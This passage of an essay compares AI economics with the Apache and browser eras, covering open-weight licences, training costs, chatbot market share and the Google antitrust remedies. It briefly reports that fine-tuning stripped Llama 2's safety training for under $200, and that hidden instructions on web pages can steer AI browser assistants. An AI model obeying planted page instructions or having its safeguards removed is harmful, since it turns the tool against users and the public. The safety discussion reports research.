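The closest equivalent to an Apache module is an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model without changing the original ones. A hospital could train one on its own reports and remove it later. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained with, and AI companies mostly replace models instead of maintaining them. When a better model comes out, the hospital has to train another adapter, whereas Apache module authors could rely on an interface that changed little between releases.

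Fine-tuning can still change a model a great deal. Cursor, the code editor, built its Composer model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Digital Applied (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, with the rest done by Cursor. Cursor changed Kimi far more than most webmasters ever changed Apache, but this took a company with large revenues, and Moonshot could not simply add Cursor's changes to the next Kimi.

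Training methods spread more like Apache's patches. In 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan published Muon, a faster way of adjusting weights during training, which came out of a public contest to train a small model quickly. Moonshot added a fix that kept training stable and used the modified method to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. The software that runs models spreads the same way. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes new code for SGLang, an open-source inference program. Anyone can read, test and merge that code, which made the whole inference process 3 percent faster on one AMD chip.

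### Weights without the recipe

In *The World Is Something We Make* (2026), Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht compares open weights to an .exe file, a program in the form a computer runs. He writes that open-source programmers would never call such a file open, and that a model is open only if its weights, code, data and process all are. Almost no well-known models meet that standard. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the description of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

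Comparing open weights to an .exe file is a little harsh, because anyone with enough chips can train an open-weight model further, while it is very hard to improve a program from its .exe file. On the day Muse Spark Open came out, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for training it further.

A programmer who finds the faulty lines of code in Apache can correct them and rebuild the server in minutes. Now suppose a pharmacist finds that an AI model recommends a drug that regulators have withdrawn. With only the model's weights, the pharmacist can train it to stop recommending that drug. But the pharmacist needs the training data to find which documents caused the mistake and what else the model learned from them. To be certain of removing their influence, the pharmacist would have to train the model again without those documents.

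*AI's Linux Moment* (2023), an early and hopeful version of the comparison from Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, already acknowledged that AI consists of a model, its data and a costly training process as well as code, and that supporters of open source might therefore have to rethink what the term means.

### What a training run costs

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token of training text. DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. DeepSeek's technical report lists 2.79 million chip-hours and prices them at $2 each, for a total cost of $5.6 million. The table uses the same price for the other models.

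| Model | Maker | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 30.8 million | $62 million |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Ai2 | about 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Moonshot | about 4.8 million | about $10 million |

The first three rows use the makers' own figures. The last is a rough estimate that assumes Moonshot worked as efficiently as DeepSeek. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then trained it on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5, according to Willison (2026). If Robinson's fraction is right and Cursor paid similar prices, Cursor spent about another $30 million. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.5, and almost certainly cost more.

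All these figures leave out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek warns about this in its report, but many people who quoted the $5.6 million missed it. A company without DeepSeek's experience would need several times as much to repeat the work.

Apache's programmers' time was valuable too, but they could contribute it in small pieces. Someone could fix a password check on a Sunday and use it on Monday. AI developers need the money for a training run before they have anything worth testing, and half a run is of little use to whoever paid for it. This is the main reason a crowd of volunteers has never produced a leading model.

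### Every answer costs something

Copying either Apache or an AI model costs almost nothing. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so they are slow to download, but the download isn't expensive. Running the model is expensive. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes twelve of them just to hold K3.

Most users therefore pay a host. On the day K3's weights were released, Willison found the model offered at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Suppose a shop uses K3 to answer questions on its help page, and each answer takes 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The input costs 0.6 cents and the output 0.75 cents, so a million answers cost $13,500. In the days of Apache and PHP, the shop could have written its help pages once and served them a million times from a cheap hosting account.

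Smaller users can do without a data centre. Meta ran Muse Spark Open on two Apple desktop computers with a combined memory of about a terabyte. Each can read 1.2 terabytes a second from memory. If every parameter takes one byte, generating each token requires reading 42 gigabytes, which limits the pair to at most about 57 tokens a second if both machines read at once, or 29 if they take turns. That would be enough for one programmer but not for a busy website.

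Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions within three days of launching K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Ten days after the launch, Moonshot released the model's weights so that other companies could run it on their own computers. Apache's developers never had to supply computers for their users, because webmasters installed the server on their own.

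### Who can afford to give a model away?

A company can afford to give a model away if doing so helps it sell something else. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, along with much of their training data, and sells the chips that people need to run them. IBM supported Apache for a similar reason. Meta earns its money from advertising, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that this income can pay for both training and inference, which gives Meta an advantage over labs that depend on subscriptions and sales of model access.

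Meta released the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Later versions were free for nearly everyone except companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a version came out. Those companies, in practice Meta's largest rivals, needed a separate licence. Fortune (2026) judged that Llama gave Meta influence over other developers even as competitors took more of the revenue.

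Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in a July 2024 letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that large technology companies had once each built their own closed version of Unix, until Linux overtook them all. He expected AI to develop the same way. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's model, after years of building Meta's apps under Apple's rules. Meta could release its models openly, he wrote, because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

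The comparison of Llama with Linux left out how Linux was made. Many companies wrote code for Linux, and if one left, the others carried on. Only Meta trained Llama. Developers could fine-tune their copies, but they could not add improvements to the next version or produce it themselves.

So the future of Llama depended on Meta's plans, which changed. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and Meta later admitted using special unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model, available mainly inside its own products. Meta did not disclose the model's size or architecture, according to *Life After Llama*.

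The return to open weights began in August, with a small model called Muse Glimmer and a round of interviews in which Zuckerberg stressed competition with China. Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October, was the strongest American open-weight model but still behind the best Chinese ones. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the model could still spread widely, because Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality.

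Meta did not return to its 2024 policy, however. Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta had already released version 1.3. Days earlier it had announced Muse Wonder, a considerably stronger model. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance. Meta also has a commercial reason, since giving away its best model would cost it sales. It now sells access to its models, so what Zuckerberg wrote in his letter about its business model no longer holds.

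### The fine print in the Kimi and Muse licences

Kimi K3's licence, which Willison quotes, lets small companies that sell other people's models as an online service use K3 freely. If such a company's total revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

The limit applies to a company's total revenue, so a web host that earns $30 million from ordinary websites and $50,000 from K3 is over it. As IntuitionLabs explains, the condition does not cover internal use, so a bank with $30 billion in revenue that uses K3 only for its own staff needs no agreement. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it.

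| | Apache License 2.0 | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside a company | Free | Free | Free |
| Sale as a hosted service | Free | Separate agreement above $20 million a year | Separate agreement above $20 million a year |
| Label on products | None, but copies keep the notices | "Kimi K3" on large commercial products | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |
| Banned uses | None | | Military and critical infrastructure, among others |

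The Muse column follows Riley's account. Lambert gives the limit as $20 million a month in his newsletter, but his later Harvard slides group it with Kimi K3's limit. He also points out that the Muse terms cover the model's output, so developers can't be sure it is safe to train another model on that output.

An open-source licence cannot include most of these conditions. The Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against any group of people or field of use, which rules out a revenue limit and a ban on military work. IBM could ship Apache with WebSphere without asking permission, and a weapons maker could do the same with its own products. There is more precedent for the labels, since the Apache Group's first licence required advertisements that mentioned the server to credit the group.

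According to Lambert, the revenue limits are meant to let model makers collect a share of what hosts earn. The limits may also weaken the competition that makes open weights cheap. When K3 came out, seven hosts offered it on OpenRouter, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did. A revenue share would explain that, though hosts may just have copied Moonshot's price on the first day. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies have released models under the MIT licence, which has no revenue limit.

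No court has tested these licences, and many companies ignore the parts that are hard to enforce. Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Cursor reportedly makes over $1 billion a year, well above that threshold, and Digital Applied lists its compliance as unresolved. Lambert says almost nobody complies with such labelling rules and expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. Restrictions on hosting are easier to enforce because hosts have to advertise the models they sell.

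### Building a model in public

BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in July 2022 with its code and much of its data, was an early attempt to build a model as a community, and the largest. More than a thousand researchers worked on it. They agreed on data and design as volunteers, but they trained the model on a French public supercomputer with a grant worth about €3 million. They never trained a successor, so BLOOM, unlike Apache, became outdated.

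Ai2, a Seattle research institute founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has kept going longer. It has released its OLMo models with their weights, data and code since February 2024. Lambert, who helped build them, describes them in Interconnects' *Why I build open language models* as research infrastructure more than finished products. Much of the work was documentation and upkeep of large datasets, which he found boring but thought would make the models more reliable in the long run.

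Marin, which began at Stanford, comes closest to Apache's working methods. A contributor proposes an experiment on a public page, others discuss it, and someone submits the code for review. Anyone can then follow the experiment as it runs and see the results, including failures. This avoids part of the patch problem, because contributors change the training recipe, which people can read, and the next training run produces the new weights. Contributors can try a new mix of data on a small model first, but the full training run still needs a large computer. Marin trained its early models on chips that Google lent it.

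In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded model, in September 2025. Mozilla counts it among the few models whose weights, data and training code are all public. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi or Muse.

Current AI, a partnership that grew out of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, has the most money of any of these projects. Its AI Potluck plans to assemble a complete AI product from open-source parts. O'Reilly writes that Current AI has about $400 million so far of a planned $2.5 billion over five years, from the French government, foundations and companies including Google DeepMind. The $400 million would pay for about seventy final training runs on the scale of DeepSeek V3, and is about what Meta spent on buildings and equipment every two days in 2025.

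Recht thinks the obstacle is organisation. He cites his colleague Ion Stoica's view that a large AI project needs people, data and compute. Recht has met plenty of people who want to help, and he thinks Marin and Ai2 have shown how to collect data lawfully. Compute is the hard part, and he proposes a collaboration to donate and share idle machines, using O'Reilly's phrase "architecture of participation".

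Training DeepSeek V3 took as much computing as about 1,300 data-centre chips can do running nonstop for three months. Ordinary training also requires the chips to exchange results constantly, which is slow over the internet. The company Prime Intellect partly overcame this problem in 2024, when it trained a model on machines spread across three continents. But the model had only 10 billion parameters, and the contributors lent data-centre chips, not home computers.

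Recht writes that if an open model as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 existed, outsiders would learn within months to train it a thousand times more efficiently, which would change the economics of building such models. He points to DAWNBench, a Stanford contest that reduced the time and cost of training image-recognition systems. Those systems were tiny by comparison, so the thousandfold figure is speculative. He has a stronger argument from history, since machine learning advanced for decades through shared data, shared code and open competition, and that tradition produced the Nobel-winning work on protein-structure prediction. Large language models are an exception in a field that used to work much as Apache's developers did.

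Kelkar replies that people who agree on open weights may want them for different reasons. A university wants to study a model, a start-up wants a lower bill, and a government wants independence from American companies. Kimi K3 would satisfy the start-up, but not a researcher who needs the training data. The agreement may not last if a shared project has to choose which of them to serve first.

### Weights that nobody can recall

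When Apache's developers found a security hole, they published a fix, and webmasters had a reason to install it because it protected their own sites. But the person most likely to exploit a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model has no reason to install a fix and can keep the old copy forever. OpenAI or Anthropic can fix a proprietary model for every user at once, watch for misuse and close accounts.

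Safeguards are also easier to remove from released weights. Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, much as it can teach the model law or medicine. Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they removed the safeguards from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and said the model met the company's thresholds for release, but also advised developers to add their own protections. Meta had not yet published its full evaluation report when it released the weights.

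One partial remedy is to filter dangerous information out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this for text about dangerous biology. The resulting models resisted much longer attempts to restore the knowledge than models with safeguards added after training, but they could still use such information if someone supplied it in the request.

Supporters of openness don't usually deny that weights can be misused. Recht argues that outsiders can audit a fully open model and learn how to use it safely, which they can't do with a model they reach only through a company's service. Others think it would be dangerous in itself for a few companies to control the most capable systems. Scientific American quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as warning that dominance by open-weight models could instead lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI would lose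 customers if that happened, so his warning deserves the same caution as Meta's enthusiasm.

Another reply is that weights alone aren't enough to do harm. In an Interconnects episode about models on the scale of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's more powerful line, Lambert says that risk assessments should also consider the harness and the computing power needed to run the model. He estimates that the leading models of early 2026 have 3 to 5 trillion parameters, but stresses that this is a guess. Few criminals own hardware that can run a model that large, but they can rent it, and Meta's demonstration with two desktop computers suggests that hardware is becoming less of an obstacle for slightly weaker models.

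When Moonshot released K3's weights in late July 2026, Interconnected warned of a new risk of an American ban. In September, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. A ban could not have removed copies already downloaded, but it could have stopped American cloud companies from hosting the model. That would have mattered a good deal to customers who don't own a dozen data-centre chips to run it on.

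## Does control of distribution decide the winner, as it did for browsers?

Control of distribution still helps, but so far it has helped AI chatbots much less than it helped browsers in the 1990s. Microsoft's control of the routes to new users helped Internet Explorer win once the browser was good enough. Google had even more routes to users in 2026, and Gemini was a strong product, but Gemini received only about a quarter of web visits to the leading AI chatbots in October, down from its peak in June. Microsoft's Copilot, which comes with Windows, received less than 1 percent.

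### The channels of 2026

In 1997, most people got their browser through a new PC or an internet subscription. AI assistants reach people through more channels. As Chan and colleagues describe, Google has built Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its Workspace office programs. Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows, Office and its programming tools. Google has also been preparing to replace Google Assistant, the older voice assistant on Android phones, with Gemini. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* points out that this will raise Gemini's use even if people don't change their habits.

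Apple controls the iPhone but has no leading model. Siri, its voice assistant, has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT since December 2024. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models, including those behind Siri, would be based on Gemini. Google pays Apple to be the iPhone's default search engine, but in this deal Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year. The deal gives Google revenue and influence, but iPhone owners who talk to Siri aren't using the Gemini app.

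Companies often buy models through a cloud marketplace, such as Amazon Bedrock. A bank that has promised to spend $10 million a year with Amazon, for example, can spend part of that on Claude without a new contract, security review or budget. The cloud company stands between the lab and the customer, much as AOL did between browser makers and their users. But AOL promised to limit other browsers to 15 percent of the copies it shipped, while the big clouds sell competing models side by side. Claude has been available from all three of Amazon, Google and Microsoft since November 2025. The clouds also earn money from each sale, whereas Microsoft earned nothing when a PC maker installed Navigator.

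### ChatGPT's falling share

The table shows each assistant's share of web visits to the seven largest chatbots. The figures are estimates by Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, and come from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).

| | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 55.3% | 56.6% |
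| Gemini | 5.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Copilot | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

ChatGPT lost share without losing many visits. It had 6.17 billion visits in October 2025 and 6.05 billion a year later, while Gemini's visits more than doubled and Claude's rose more than sixfold. Steady use doesn't prove that ChatGPT's position is safe, since Navigator's share also fell while its number of users was still growing. ChatGPT's share recovered a little after a low of 53.7 percent in May 2026.

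Web visits leave out phone apps, where much of the use takes place. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4 percent of the market at the end of May, Gemini at 27.7 percent and Claude at about 10.3 percent (Nolan, 2026). Those shares correspond to 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million monthly users (The American Bazaar, 2026). But the marketing firm Graphite, which counted sessions on the web and in apps, estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of sessions in September (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

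Counting people and counting sessions can give very different results. Someone who opens ChatGPT 30 times in a month and Gemini once is one user of each, but ChatGPT gets 30 of the 31 sessions. ChatGPT leads on both Sensor Tower's measure, which is better for judging how many people Google can reach, and Graphite's, which better shows which assistant people rely on.

Copilot's share is the hardest to judge, because most of its users reach it through Windows, the Edge browser or Office and never visit its website. Paid use was also low. In January 2026, Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for the Office version of Copilot, compared with more than 450 million paid Office seats for businesses. Salience, a British search-marketing agency, reports from Similarweb data that American use of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app fell by 31 percent between June 2025 and May 2026.

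### Do defaults still work?

The best evidence that default placement affects which AI platform people use comes from comparing phones. Among people who use dedicated AI platforms, 73 percent of Android owners reported using Gemini, compared with 49 percent of iPhone owners, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. PYMNTS attributes the gap to default placement, but some of it may arise because people who buy Android phones are more likely to use Google's other products already.

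Even if the default caused the whole gap in Gemini use between Android and iPhone owners, its effect was 24 percentage points. In August 1998 Internet Explorer had 87 percent of users at AOL and CompuServe and about 30 percent at internet providers without restrictive contracts, a gap of 57 points. The measures differ, because the browser figures are shares of use and the Gemini figures count anyone who uses it at all. But half of the iPhone owners used Gemini without having it as their default, and the Android owners were free to install ChatGPT.

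Gemini's share of web visits isn't consistently higher where Android is more common either. Nearly all phones in India run Android, yet Gemini had 20 percent of the visits there in September, compared with ChatGPT's 64 percent. In Japan, where iPhones are unusually common, Gemini had more than 35 percent. These figures exclude the Gemini app, where an Android default should help most. But in the United States, the app's monthly users grew by only 31 percent in the year to May 2026, while ChatGPT's grew by 87 percent and Claude's by 349 percent.

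Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) credits Gemini's rise on the web to the distribution Google already owned. The timing suggests that quality mattered too. Gemini's rapid growth in late 2025 and early 2026 coincided with Gemini 3 and a popular image generator, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the new model had helped. Gemini's share then fell for four straight months after June 2026, although Google still owned Android, Chrome and Search. Internet Explorer also needed both a decent product and good distribution, but it kept gaining share once it had them.

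Claude had no phone, operating system or search engine to promote it. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 73.6 percent of Claude's web traffic was direct, which usually means that people typed the address or used a bookmark. The share of new users still using it after six months rose from 25 to 45 percent. Opening another chatbot takes a few seconds, whereas people who wanted another browser in the 1990s had to find out that it existed and then wait for a long download.

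Google's strongest channel may be AI Overviews, which these comparisons miss. These summaries appear automatically above ordinary search results and have kept spreading, while use of AI Mode, which people have to choose, levelled off and then declined slightly. Someone who gets a good enough answer on the search page has no reason to open a chatbot. But 95 percent of ChatGPT's users also use Google, so the two habits can coexist.

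### Using several assistants at once

Chan and colleagues doubt that AI will have a single winner because people can multi-home, or use several assistants. Browsers all did much the same job, so a second one added little, but one person might use ChatGPT for everyday questions, Claude for programming and Google's NotebookLM to turn a document into a podcast. A default assistant can't easily lock such a person in, since every other assistant is available through the browser.

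The figure they cite is weak evidence that multi-homing is the norm. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from the app-tracking firm Apptopia showing that one in five AI users uses multiple apps, which means four in five used only one. The count covers only apps, so it misses anyone who has ChatGPT on a phone and opens Gemini in a browser.

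Other counts depend heavily on whom the researchers asked. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI assistants, only 17.6 percent used just one platform. The survey was small and included only 45 Claude users. Those who used more assistants alongside Claude tended to be less satisfied with it, so some may have been looking for a replacement rather than building a set of tools. Similarweb, in figures reproduced by Salience, estimates that 494 million people use ChatGPT, 310 million use Gemini and 86 million use Claude. Only 29 million use all three, which is about a third of Claude's users but about 6 percent of ChatGPT's.

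People who pay for AI seem more willing to have two products. YipitData's *37.8% of Google Paid AI Subscribers Also Paid a Rival* (2026) examined the emailed receipts of 17,130 Americans with one of Google's paid AI plans and found that 24.5 percent had also paid for Claude during the first half of 2026. That figure includes anyone who paid for Claude for a month and then cancelled, so the share paying for both at any one time was probably lower.

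Multi-homing, or using several assistants, also doesn't rule out a dominant company. Suppose 80 out of 100 people use only ChatGPT and the other 20 use both ChatGPT and Gemini. Then one in five people uses more than one assistant, but everyone uses ChatGPT. ChatGPT's falling share is better evidence against a single winner than the number of people who use more than one assistant.

Companies have a different reason for using several AI providers at once. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) surveyed business leaders and found that companies did this probably because they had learned from earlier technology purchases to fear dependence on one supplier. Three of the four researchers had advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on competition questions in AI. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found the same behaviour in four popular applications that bought models through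 OpenRouter, each using a different mix.

A company can have several suppliers and still be tied to each of them. An insurer might process claims with Claude, write email with Copilot and translate letters with Gemini. It would appear in a survey as having three providers, but to move claims processing to Gemini it would have to retest its instructions, repeat a compliance review and retrain staff. Chan and colleagues warn that this kind of lock-in could be much stronger than anything browser defaults achieved. The rapid switching on Vercel's gateway suggests that software companies aren't locked in this way yet. Insurers and hospitals are more likely to be, because they change systems slowly.

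So far, owning the office software hasn't decided which AI lab a company chooses either. Nolan cites a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, OpenAI's at 25 percent and Google's at about 20 percent.

### Who pays for a free answer?

Microsoft could give its browser away because it paid for it with profit from Windows, a practice economists call cross-subsidy. "Our business model works even if all Internet software is free," Gates said, in a remark an economist quoted at the antitrust trial. Netscape had no second business of that size. Google can likewise use profit from search to offer Gemini cheaply or include it in products people already have.

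Giving away an AI assistant takes a much larger subsidy than giving away a browser did. Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year improving Internet Explorer, and another million users added almost nothing to that cost. Google reported 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app in July. If each user cost Google $1 a month, the total would be $11.4 billion a year, and it would rise whenever people asked more questions. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could afford that, since it made well over $100 billion in profit in 2025. A smaller company would have to charge its users, find investors or sell advertisements.

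OpenAI has begun selling ads in ChatGPT. They appeared in 26 percent of American conversations by mid-2026, up from 14 percent a month earlier. This weakens one advantage Google had over a company dependent on subscriptions. Google also has a reason to hold Gemini back, because Gemini competes with its search page.

OpenAI and Anthropic also buy computing power from companies that compete with them. Microsoft and Google are two of the three largest cloud providers. Netscape depended on Microsoft to a lesser degree. Microsoft held back technical details of Windows 95, but Netscape never had to pay Microsoft for every page a customer viewed. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, which can save it a cloud provider's markup. For example, if an answer costs 1 cent to compute and the cloud provider and the lab each add 50 percent, the lab pays 1.5 cents and the customer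 pays 2.25 cents. A company that owns both businesses could add 50 percent once and charge 1.5 cents.

A cloud company has reasons not to put too much pressure on an AI lab. Google owns part of Anthropic and earns money by renting chips to it, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Labs can also turn to other suppliers, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it agreed to use one of SpaceX's data centres. Still, when computing power is scarce, a supplier that also makes a competing model has to decide whether to serve its own customers or the lab's first.

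### What the courts ordered

Judges and regulators have twice tried to open markets that Microsoft controlled, and Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, used those precedents in the case over Google Search. In August 2024 he found that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly, largely by paying Apple, phone makers and browser makers to make Google their exclusive default search engine. He chose the remedies in September 2025.

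| | Microsoft, United States (2002) | Microsoft, European Union (2004) | Google, United States (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on contracts | No retaliation against PC makers that promote competing software; the same terms for the 20 largest | None | No exclusive deals for Search, Chrome or Gemini |
| What the company must share | Windows functions, and the protocols PCs use to talk to Microsoft's servers | Protocols that competing office servers need to work with Windows | Part of its search index, some user data, search results and text advertisements |
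| What it may still do | Supply Internet Explorer with Windows | Supply Media Player with Windows, if it also offers a version without it | Pay to be the default; keep Chrome |
| Fine | None | €497 million, with more later for delay | None |

The American judgment against Microsoft came out of a settlement and, after extensions, lasted until 2011. It let PC makers hide Internet Explorer's icon but allowed Microsoft to leave the browser's code in Windows.

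The European Commission's order concerned the servers that let people in an office share files and printers. Microsoft fought it in court until September 2007. That December, the developers of Samba, a free program that lets Linux machines do this job for Windows PCs, paid a one-off €10,000 for the documents they needed. This was a real gain for open source, but it came more than three and a half years after the order. Chan and colleagues want regulators to encourage AI products to work together in a similar way. AI models can lose half of their gateway traffic in six weeks, so the market would have changed by the time an order that slow took effect.

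Mehta included AI in the remedies to stop Google from using what he called "the same anticompetitive playbook" for Gemini. According to Winston & Strawn, a law firm, the final judgment covers Gemini, its successors and any other Google product that fits the definition. Google's lawyer had asked to keep bundling Gemini with Maps and YouTube. TechYes reports that Mehta worried this would give Google "leverage" over phone makers that needed those apps. Phone makers can now offer ChatGPT beside Gemini. Google may still pay them to favour its products, but they must be free to change the default each year.

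AI companies that plan to compete in search and meet the security standards can also receive some of Google's search data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). A qualifying competitor gets a one-time copy of certain index data to help it build its own index. For five years it can also show Google's results, for at most 40 percent of its queries in the first year and a smaller share later, so that it has time to improve without depending on Google permanently. A technical committee, modeled on the one in the Microsoft judgment, helps enforce these terms.

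Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole verdict overturned and argues that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the best search engine, as MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports. The Justice Department and the states accept that Google will keep Chrome but want the payments banned. Mehta had acknowledged that distributors would probably stay with Google because it could pay the most. He allowed the payments because a ban might hurt the companies that receive them, and because AI companies had more money to compete than ordinary search engines did. He said he would reconsider if competition did not recover.

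The states answer that Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Two technology-policy specialists, Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali, told the appeals court in August 2026 that the search monopoly had paid for Google's AI (PPC Land (2026) summarises their brief). The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) goes further and claims that Google is using default payments to dominate AI. Gemini's web share was already falling when it was published. Its argument about the future is harder to dismiss, because Google can afford to keep paying through a bad year.

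The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The government filed the case in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

### Did the Microsoft case make room for Google?

Supporters of antitrust enforcement, such as the law professor Tim Wu, often say that the case against Microsoft helped Google, because Microsoft could otherwise have used Internet Explorer to push people towards its own search engine. The 2002 judgment did restrict some of Microsoft's old tactics. In 2006 Dell agreed to put Google's search software on new PCs, and Microsoft could not threaten Dell's Windows licence as it had threatened Compaq's. A year later, after Google complained about Windows Vista's file-search program, Microsoft agreed to let users choose another. Gates has said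 that the case also distracted Microsoft from building a phone operating system that could have beaten Android, though he has an obvious reason to blame the case rather than a mistake of his own.

The first argument against this view is that the judgment did not mention web search. When Google complained in 2006 that Internet Explorer's new search box favoured Microsoft's engine, the Justice Department declined to act because users could easily change the setting. Microsoft had also been slow to develop search for reasons of its own. MSN bought its search results from other companies until early 2005, by which time Google was earning billions. Until Microsoft had a good search engine of its own, it would have gained little by forcing people to use its search.

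Microsoft's later experience supports both sides of the argument over whether the antitrust case against it saved Google. Judge Mehta found that about 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser went to Bing, Microsoft's own search engine and the default on Edge. Microsoft might therefore have seriously damaged Google in 2002 if it had tried. But most people had left Microsoft's browsers for Chrome by the time of Mehta's finding, and those who stayed may care less about which search engine they use. The case against Microsoft probably protected Google's deals with PC makers, but the evidence that it saved Google from being shut out is much weaker.

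### The browser returns

In 2025 AI companies began making browsers. Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, released Comet in July, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas in October. Other AI browsers included Opera's Neon and Dia. The software company Atlassian agreed to buy Dia's maker for $610 million. All four browsers use Google's Chromium code.

An AI browser has an assistant that can read the page on the screen and, with permission, click and type in it. Someone looking for a flat could open ten advertisements and ask for a table of rents and commuting times. Because the user is already logged in to various sites, the assistant can also book a viewing or order groceries. The browser is valuable to its maker for two reasons that Netscape would have recognised. The maker chooses which assistant appears first and can see what the user does on other companies' sites. The browser is also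 risky because a malicious page can contain hidden instructions that the assistant may follow.

During the search case, an OpenAI executive testified that his company would want to buy Chrome if a court forced a sale, and in August 2025 Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for it. On 2 September Mehta refused to order a sale. About two weeks later Google began giving Gemini in Chrome to desktop users across the United States, and in January 2026 it added an agent for paying subscribers that could carry out tasks on websites. Microsoft had already added a Copilot mode to Edge. Companies with new browsers must therefore persuade people to leave browsers that are gaining many of the same features.

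Comet and Atlas have one advantage over Netscape. They share an engine with Chrome, so websites look the same in all three, and Google can't easily use special page features to drive people back to Chrome. But the new browsers depend on Google's code and on Google's decisions about it. They also need websites to cooperate. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity to stop Comet's assistant from shopping in its store on customers' behalf.

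Anthropic began with a Chrome extension rather than its own browser. The extension lets Claude read and act on web pages, so users don't have to switch browsers. It relies on the extension system that Google had just rewritten in a way that weakened ad blockers.
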